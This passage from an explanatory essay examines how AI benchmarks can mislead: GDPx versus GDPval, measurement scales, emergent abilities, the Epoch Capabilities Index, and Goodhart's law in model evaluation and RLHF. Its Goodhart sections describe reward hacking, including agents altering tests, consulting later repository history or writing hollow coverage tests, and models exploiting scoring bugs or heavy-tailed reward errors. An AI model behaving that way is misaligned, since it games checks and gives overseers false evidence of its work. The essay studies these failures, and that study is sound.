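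Kearns found signs of something similar in real data. The dominant factor in the ordinary factor analysis appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Size is a plausible cause of real ability, so the factor can still reflect real ability. But what a higher score on one benchmark implies about other abilities depends on why the score rose. If the developer built a larger model, other abilities probably improved too. But the old correlation gives little reason to expect better legal work from a model of the same size that was just trained on more mathematics problems.

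The design of the benchmarks may also contribute to the common factor. Most consist of self-contained problems whose answers a program can check, because these are the easiest to mark. A model that is good at self-contained problems will do well on nearly all of these benchmarks, however varied their subjects. The correlation between their scores can't show how the model would do at work where the problem isn't neatly stated.

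### Work with and without the context supplied

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on realistic office work, such as writing a legal memo or preparing a financial forecast. *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, and its tasks draw on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Benchmark Puts AI Productivity to the Test as CFOs Demand ROI* reports that the benchmark has 1,320 tasks and that each takes an expert about seven hours. Judges compared the models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* lists a highest score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, although Mercor's marking may differ from OpenAI's.

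GDPval supplies the context a model needs for each task, which a human professional usually has to find by searching old emails or asking a colleague which spreadsheet is current. OpenAI acknowledges that its one-shot tasks don't capture work in which a model has to build up context or improve a document over several drafts. *GDPval* also reports that models did better when they got more context, so their scores depend partly on the context supplied.

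GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, makes the model find much of the context itself. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies, in 11 domains including chip design, biology, finance and law. The business site Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts, as a junior employee would.

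Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November.

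Comparing GDPval with GDPx doesn't establish that models can do professional work but can't find the material for it, because the two benchmarks differ in several other ways. SemiAnalysis chose very hard tasks for GDPx so that the best models would have room to improve. GDPval compares the quality of a model's work with an expert's, while the law and finance tasks in GDPx are pass or fail by default, so a nearly complete answer scores zero. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same finance task twice, once with all 2,000 files and once with only the few that matter.

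Another test offers some support for the idea that finding context is difficult. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which scatters the relevant facts over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. That figure is low partly because the marking is strict, so the pattern of errors is more informative. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could only have found by combining several sources.

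The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* covers BankerToolBench, a benchmark in which models must search collections of deal documents and financial databases. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 16% of the tasks, and the bankers judged none of the models' work ready to send to a client. However, more than half of the bankers said they would use the work as a starting point, so a model with a low pass rate can still be useful.

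GDPval is therefore good evidence that models can often match a professional's document when someone has already collected the material they need. It is much weaker evidence that they can do the professional's job. GDPx comes closer to testing the whole job in the domains it covers, but its tasks are unusually hard, so low scores on it don't show that models are bad at ordinary work in those domains.

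The two benchmarks also deliberately cover different kinds of work. OpenAI chose sectors by their share of US output, then occupations by total pay. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call that approach a mistake because they expect most early AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are worth their cost. They left out government, real estate and insurance. That is reasonable for a test of the most profitable uses of AI, but they also present GDPx as a measure of general agentic capability, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks independently. Raji and colleagues' objection applies to that description because GDPx's domains reflect a revenue forecast.

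Some of the GDPx scores also depend on safety classifiers, programs that block a model from dangerous work. When SemiAnalysis excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the domains where classifiers sometimes intervene, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. Kan and colleagues think both rankings are defensible. The full ranking is more relevant to a customer who needs help with biology, and the reduced one is better evidence of what the models could do without the classifiers.

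Kan and colleagues also supported GDPx at its launch by saying that its ranking matched their own impression of the models. Later that month, many users on Twitter preferred Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra, while GDPx put Astra well ahead. Kan and colleagues replied that most of these users don't work on hard enough problems to see the difference. They may be right, but agreement with people's impressions is weak evidence for a benchmark if its developers would have explained away a disagreement.

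## Choosing a metric: what the size of a gain means

A benchmark that measures the right ability and ranks models correctly can still be a poor guide to how much better one model is than another. The third premise is that equal gains in score are equal gains in ability. Whether this is true depends on what kind of scale the score provides.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only the order of results. For example, finishing positions in a race show who beat whom, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

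On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as one for length or time, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one journey twice as long as another.

Ranking models requires only an ordinal scale, but claiming that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, and claiming that one model is ten times better than another requires a ratio scale.

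The percentage of items solved is a ratio scale for counting items. A model that solves 40 items out of 100 has solved twice as many as one that solves 20. But as a measure of ability, the percentage is usually only ordinal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to a school exam. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

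A score of zero is also misleading, because it can hide differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Saturation hides differences at the top of the scale in the same way.

### How the choice of tasks stretches the scale

Suppose two developers each write a test with easy, medium and hard problems, and each year's best model masters one more level. The first developer writes 10 easy problems, 80 medium and 10 hard. The second writes 40 easy, 20 medium and 40 hard.

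| Best model in | Score on the first test | Score on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Year 2 | 90% | 60% |
| Year 3 | 100% | 100% |

On the first test, scores rise by 80 points and then barely increase. On the second, the gain grows from 20 points a year to 40. The models are the same, and both tests rank them correctly. The curves differ only because the developers wrote different numbers of problems at each level.

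Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (February 2026) compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of the body and compresses others. Including many tasks of similar difficulty in a benchmark stretches that part of the scale, so a small gain in ability there produces a large gain in score.

Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath, which then had 300 problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last one, it has solved about 60 more problems. Its developer may have found a training method that makes models much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may be similar and the model may have learned the one skill they all required. Nobody can tell which from the score without looking at the problems. Vaintrob argues that anyone who does this is using the benchmark as a collection of test cases and no longer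 as a ruler.

Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. She describes one model that solves about 40% of the lower-tier problems and 20% of the hardest tier, and another that solves 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems deserve, and the benchmark's developers set that weight when they decide how many problems from each tier to include.

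Vaintrob makes exceptions for measures with natural units, such as the profits an agent earns, how much faster people work with AI help, and the length of tasks a model can complete (METR's time horizons). She also trusts the units of some narrower measures, such as Elo ratings in games, because those units come from the activity itself. She is less worried about benchmarks whose developers sampled tasks in a principled way, possibly including GDPval.

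Even a metric with a natural unit may not be proportional to what people care about. Chatbot Arena's ratings, for example, can be converted into the odds that voters prefer one model to another. If a new model is only slightly better but every voter notices, it will win nearly every comparison and get a far higher rating, because the rating depends on how often voters prefer the model, not on how much better they find it.

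### How a steady improvement can look like a leap

The scoring rule can distort the curve as much as the choice of tasks. Many tasks take several steps, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each of L steps right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it answers correctly with probability p^L.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
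| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

If the three rows are successive models, scores on the ten-step tasks rise by 25 points and then by 30, which looks like steady progress. On the fifty-step tasks, the second model barely improves on the first, and then the third gains 53 points. Someone who saw only the fifty-step results might conclude that the developer of the third model had made a breakthrough.

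Researchers argued about curves like this in the early 2020s. Some had reported that language models suddenly gained abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, once they passed a certain size, and called these abilities emergent. The reports worried people concerned with AI safety, since a dangerous ability might arrive with as little warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the metric. They tested models of different sizes from the GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks. When they gave credit only for completely correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same answers by roughly how many tokens would need to change to correct each one, performance rose smoothly with model size.

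They also made the tests longer. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries will usually score zero on a test of 100 items, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent. With more items, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under two metrics that give full credit for the right answer and none for a near miss. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

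Their formula assumes that a model's errors are independent. They acknowledge that this is untrue, but the formula still gave curves of roughly the right shape. The more serious objections concern jumps that remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pre-training loss (their error at predicting text) instead of their size. On two multiple-choice exams, the probability that the models gave to the right answer, like their accuracy, improved markedly only once this loss fell below a certain level.

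*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to do addition, each starting from different random numbers. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain sudden gains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time.

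The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 8.5, which is below their threshold for a jump, even though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reasons to distrust a jump that appears only under all-or-nothing marking, but they did not show that every jump is an illusion.

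A smoother metric isn't always better. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what a metric shows about mastery of the task. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and the correct digits don't help a customer who needs the total. Partial credit is more useful to a researcher looking for early signs that an ability is developing, while all-or-nothing marking is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model now.

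### One success or success every time

Because a model's output varies from run to run, the score also depends on how many tries the model gets and whether one or all of them must succeed. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent try. In four tries, the probability of at least one success (often written pass@4) is 1 − 0.3^4, or 99%, while the probability of four successes (often written pass^4) is 0.7^4, or 24%.

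The 99% applies when you have a way to recognise a good answer. A programmer with thorough tests, for example, can run the agent four times and keep the version that passes. The 24% applies when the agent has to succeed all four times with nobody checking, as it might if a shop let it issue refunds. The 70% is the success rate to expect from a single try.

The same improvement can look very different under these measures. If the agent's chance of success on each try rises from 70% to 90%, the chance of at least one success in four tries goes from 99.2% to 99.99%, which hardly shows on a chart. The chance of succeeding on all four tries goes from 24% to 66%.

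A benchmark average also doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on the same items. One agent might have a 70% chance of solving each item, while another always solves the same 70% of items and never solves the rest. Both average 70%, but the second agent also scores 70% on both four-try measures. It is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Distinguishing the two agents requires repeated trials on each item.

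How much reliability matters depends on the task. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific discoveries. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, and raising this to 99.9% is a big improvement because it removes nine in ten errors. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be extremely valuable, and improving its success rate would matter less than getting the first successes.

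### What the success costs

A success rate doesn't measure cost. Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks at $10 a try, while agent B solves 70% at $1 a try. Dividing the cost of a try by the success rate gives $12.50 per solved task for A and about $1.43 for B. If tries are independent and an automatic test can recognise a correct answer, B can also retry after a failure. With up to two tries, B solves 91% of tasks at an average cost of $1.30 per task attempted, so it solves more tasks than A at a lower cost.

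If a person has to check every answer, and each check takes $100 worth of their time, a solved task costs about $138 with A and $144 with B. A is now the cheaper choice, despite its higher price per try, because less of the checker's time is spent on wrong answers. A leaderboard that shows only success rates would rank A first in both cases, and one that shows only the price per try would rank B first.

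### How the Epoch Capabilities Index builds a common scale

Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks would solve the problem, because their distortions may have a common cause and so might not cancel out. For instance, when existing benchmarks can't separate the current models, developers have a reason to build new ones that can. A large collection of benchmarks may therefore contain too many tasks near the level of current models, which would stretch that part of the scale. She also thinks a combined score makes it harder to keep track of what anyone wanted to measure.

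The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt at such a combination. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, much as a chess website can give ratings to both its players and its puzzles. Ho and colleagues set out the method, which predicts each model's score on each benchmark with this equation:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. If the slope is 1, the predicted score is 27% for a model one unit below the difficulty, 73% for a model one unit above it, and 88% for a model two units above it. With a steep slope, the score goes from very low to very high over a narrow range of ability.

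The equation lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, and that it and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 1. Model B scores 88% on it, so its ability is 2. B also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is also 3, two units above A's.

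Real scores don't fit together exactly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions came closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

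Epoch AI rescales the index for convenience, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no true zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. But Epoch AI treats the index as an interval scale. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

A difference in points is easier to understand when compared with the gap between two well-known models, or converted into the scores the index predicts on a particular benchmark. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The points don't account for speed or price, which Ho and colleagues list as a limitation because both affect how capable a model seems to users.

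### Is the straight line a discovery?

According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and the rise has been linear. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

The trend this line shows is a real discovery. Ho and colleagues gave the computer no release dates, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher or improve at a steady pace. The trend also doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the calculation 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

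Other methods rank models in a similar order. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler model to results on individual tasks, and its ranking of 74 AI models has a correlation of 0.84 with ECI's. However, a correlation between rankings doesn't show whether the steps on the scale are equal.

The size of a gain in ability depends on the curve used to fit the scores. Ho and colleagues used a logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on that curve is the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the first gain is about three times the second. Both fitted the scores about equally well, so the data gave little reason to prefer either. The choice affects small gaps between models more than the overall trend.

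But a more drastic change of scale would also fit the data. We could replace each model's ability with its strength, defined as e (about 2.718) to the power of its ability, transform each benchmark's difficulty in the same way, and rewrite the equation to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one version over the other. Yet on the new scale, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year, and the straight line becomes an exponential curve.

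So the finding is that new models keep beating older ones on harder benchmarks, at a pace that is steady on the logistic scale. The idea that each year adds the same amount of ability is an assumption built into that scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about ECI's straight line and the steep exponential curve of time horizons, which it calls essentially one picture drawn on two different axes.

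We can't tell which scale is right from people's impressions. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is poor because it has scores on few of the benchmarks. The scale may also not match what people mean by a big improvement.

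A change in slope is even harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time, so they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

The benchmarks also changed during this period. Many of the new ones tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that this tilted the index towards the new models' strengths and made progress look faster than it was. The paper calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would also fit the data. One useful check would be to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release and see whether the acceleration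 remains.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead starts by rating what each task demands of a system. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The ratings cover 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and don't depend on which other models took the test, which removes one source of distortion. But someone still has to decide what counts as one level of demand, and equal steps in the ratings may not be equal steps in ability.

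### Matching the metric to the decision

Since no metric has equal steps for every purpose, it makes sense to start from the decision and work back to the number.

| Decision | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| Which model to use for work that software can check | Cost per solved task, allowing for retries |
| Whether to let an agent work without supervision | Success on every one of many tries |
| Whether a model could do something dangerous | Success on at least one of many tries |
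| Whether a new ability is on its way | Partial credit, on a large number of items |
| Which of two models is stronger when they took different tests | ECI, read as a ranking |
| Whether an upgrade is worth paying for | Time or money saved on the buyer's own work |

Money and time have an advantage as metrics in the last of these decisions because the buyer cares about them directly. If a company saves $200,000 a year with one model and $100,000 with another, it knows the first saving is twice as large, even if it doesn't know whether the first model is twice as capable.

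Claims about the speed of progress are very sensitive to the scale, so an apparent acceleration should be checked by plotting the same results with at least one other reasonable metric, such as partial credit instead of all-or-nothing marking. If the acceleration disappears, it may have come from the metric. If it remains, the next step is to look at the items behind it. After a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, for example, a list of the 60 newly solved problems and the skills they require would be better evidence of what had changed than the shape of the curve.

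## Goodhart's law: what happens when a measure is optimised

When researchers build a benchmark, they can check its scores only against the models that exist at the time. Developers then spend months or years trying to raise those scores, which may end up being a poorer guide to ability than they were at the start. Optimisation pressure is how hard developers, or a training process, select for a high value of a measure. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target under that pressure. The fourth premise, that scores still track ability after optimisation, holds only to the extent that a benchmark avoids this effect.

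### Three wordings of the law

The law began as a remark about central banks by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation increasingly set targets for the money supply, which they hoped would be easier to manage. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the one that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke and had only limited evidence for it.

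The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view of social statistics at around the same time. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. His example was school tests, which can be valuable indicators of achievement under normal teaching. When high scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the education suffers too.

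The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was thinking of exams, which are less useful for distinguishing between students when good results are expected.

Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell make different claims. Goodhart's is about prediction. A relationship that held before a policy may not hold under it. Strathern's is about whether a measure can still distinguish good from bad. Only Campbell's implies that the thing being measured gets worse, because pupils who spend the year practising for a test may learn less. Strathern also dropped Goodhart's "tend to", which turned a tendency into a rule without exceptions.

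Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns genuine statistical relationships, which depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Similarly, a benchmark's link to ability depends on how developers train their models. A set of school mathematics problems may stop being a good indicator of wider ability once everybody trains models on such problems.

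### Selecting for luck as well as ability

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a benchmark. That version is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, or unusually well suited to that test.

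We can work out how much of its score to believe. Let a candidate's score be U = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the error. Suppose V and E are independent, follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and average zero, with variances σV² and σE². Then the average true value of the candidates that score u is:

E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

The E before the square bracket means "expected value". For normal variables, the best prediction of V from U is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because V and E are independent, the covariance is σV² and the variance of U is σV² + σE². If V and E have equal variances, they have the same distribution, so when they add up to u, each is on average half of u.

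With both variances set to 1, the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6, but that candidate's true value averages only about 2.3.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if the developer could select for it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

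An average candidate has a true value of zero, so the score overstates the winner's advantage by a factor of two in every row. The advantage is still real, and under these assumptions it keeps growing as the developer tries more candidates, so harder selection does no harm.

The same model helps explain Strathern's wording. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71. Among the top 1% by score, it is only about 0.30, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. But their average true value is about 1.9, far above that of an ordinary candidate. A leaderboard can therefore rank the leading models poorly even though selecting for the score has made all of them much better.

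Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. Both claims are right, since the correction improves the estimate but doesn't change which option was chosen. Multiplying the winner's score of 4.6 by one half gives a sound estimate of its value, 2.3, but choosing with a perfect measure would have yielded 3.2.

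The correction can also change which candidate ranks first if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose model A scores 4 on a short test with an error variance of 3, and model B scores 2 on a longer test with an error variance of one third. If true values again have a variance of 1, A's score shrinks to 1 and B's to 1.5, so B is the better choice.

Adding items helps more because it reduces the error. If the errors on different items are independent, quadrupling the number of items cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then has an expected true value of 2.9.

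Developers can also retest the winner on fresh items. Its new score will average 2.3, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. But a retest removes only luck. If the model won partly because it handles the test's answer format well, it will keep that advantage on new items in the same format.

Regression to the mean may explain some of what Goodhart saw. Each country had chosen the money measure with the most stable record, and the most stable of several records is likely to be stable partly by chance.

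### Leaving the range where the measure worked

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure to values where its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Its readings predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane. The relationship can also be more complicated than the available data showed, just as a short piece of a curve may look like a straight line.

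Benchmarks that use a trained judge are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) imagine a judge trained on answers in which longer ones were always better. The judge would learn to score longer answers higher, so a model optimised for its scores would write longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra words help. They had seen models trained on human feedback produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

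*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from programming. Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. High coverage is normally a sign of careful testing, but an AI agent told to maximise coverage can write tests that run every line and check almost nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant might call this manipulation of the measure instead, and they accept that their variants of Goodhart's law often occur together.

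Bayes' rule helps less here, because data from the ordinary range may not show what happens beyond it. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid the problem, which suggests optimising less hard and staying close to familiar behaviour. The alternative is to collect new evidence at the top of the range. With an AI judge, for example, experts could check whether the highest-scoring answers are better than those just below them.

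### Moving the measure without moving its cause

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the target. In another example from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, programs with many unit tests (checks on small pieces of code) tend to be more reliable because careful programmers write more tests. Telling an AI agent to add tests increases their number without making the agent more careful.

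This variant depends on the difference between selecting and intervening. A company choosing between two existing programs might do well to pick the one with more tests. But ordering the other program's developers to write more tests may not make it more reliable, even though both decisions rest on the same statistics.

Benchmark scores often share a cause in this way. Mathematics and law scores, for example, may rise together only because larger models do better at both, so training one model on mathematics won't necessarily improve its legal work. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who teaches pupils general test-taking skills. The pupils' results on two tests will then probably be less closely related, which makes each result weaker evidence about the other, even if the pupils are no worse off.

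The remedy is for a developer to test for causation by raising the score in the intended way, for example by training on a certain type of problem, and checking whether the target changes too. Sometimes it does. *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), a blog post, gives hand-washing as a counterexample to Goodhart's wording. Hand-washing was associated with less infectious disease before governments began to require it of food workers. Because washing removes germs, making people wash more should still reduce disease.

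### When someone else wants the score to be high

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

Customers use benchmarks to find the best model, while developers want high scores to help sell their own. This gives developers a reason to tolerate leaked answers or test many variants in private. A model can also raise its score without solving the task. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might alter the tests or look up the human solution in the repository's later history, so Epoch AI removes that history before running SWE-bench Verified.

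Developers can also exploit a measure without cheating on any item. Suppose voters on a benchmark are biased towards chatty models, and a developer earns more from models that keep users talking. Chattiness and the ability to keep users talking may be unrelated across the models it could build. But if it enters only models that have both, customers who choose by the score will also be choosing the models that keep them talking longest. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple mathematical model of this, the developer knows how customers will choose and selects for the product of its own goal and the error in the customers' measure.

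Statistical corrections are of limited use against an opponent who can adapt to them. It is better to make cheating difficult with secret items and isolated test environments, to penalise it, or to give the developer a reason to want what the customer wants. Someone independent should also check the results because, as Goodhart observes, authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it and may ignore manipulation that helps them do so.

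### Why rare, large errors matter

Harder selection always helped in the example with normal errors because very large errors were extremely rare. Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has found a bug in the scoring program that adds a random bonus, between 100 and a million points, to their score. The bug is unrelated to the candidate's true value. If any candidates have found the bug, one of them will win.

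With ten candidates, there is a 1% chance that any has found the bug, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.08. With 100, the expected true value rises to 1.60. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one has found the bug, and the expected true value falls to 0.84. With 10,000, it is almost zero, which is about what the developer would get by picking a candidate at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of candidates that reach the required score falls back to the average for all candidates as that score rises. If the error has a light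 enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value instead grows without limit.

In the heavy-tailed case, optimisation ends up useless but not harmful. If error and true value are independent, accepting only candidates above some score can't lower the average true value, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass. Optimisation can do harm only if the error is connected to the true value, as it would be if exploiting the bug also damaged a working program. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless outcome the weak form of Goodhart's law and the harmful outcome the strong form. They too find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

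Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains a language model to get high rewards from it. To limit the effect of the reward model's mistakes, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities for its answers differ more from the original model's.

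This penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as usual nearly all the time but very occasionally give an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. Giving a 10,000-point answer once in 10,000 times adds one point to the average reward, the same as giving a 100-point answer once in 100 times, but changes the model's behaviour much less. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, the average can become as high as you like while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The answers may be no more useful overall than before.

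Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models to see whether this danger was realistic. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, and even a deliberate search for strings with very high rewards found only small gains. So the errors were probably light-tailed. However, they warn that errors are unlikely to be independent of true value in practice, and that future reward models could be different.

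A bounded reward also prevents unlimited errors, and most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. But if models that solve the tasks as intended score around 60%, a model that gets full marks through an exploit will still rank above them.

### What happened to over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao and colleagues, who used language models of the GPT-3 generation. They wanted to know how a model's actual performance changes as it gets higher rewards from an imperfect reward model. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth.

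They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and kept 10% of the comparisons for checking. They used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

One method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence from ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. Gao and colleagues write d for its square root and found that the gold reward followed this formula:

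R(d) = d(α − βd)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. At first the αd term dominates and the true reward rises. It peaks when d = α/(2β), then falls. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, and drops to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. (The two coefficients are invented for illustration.)

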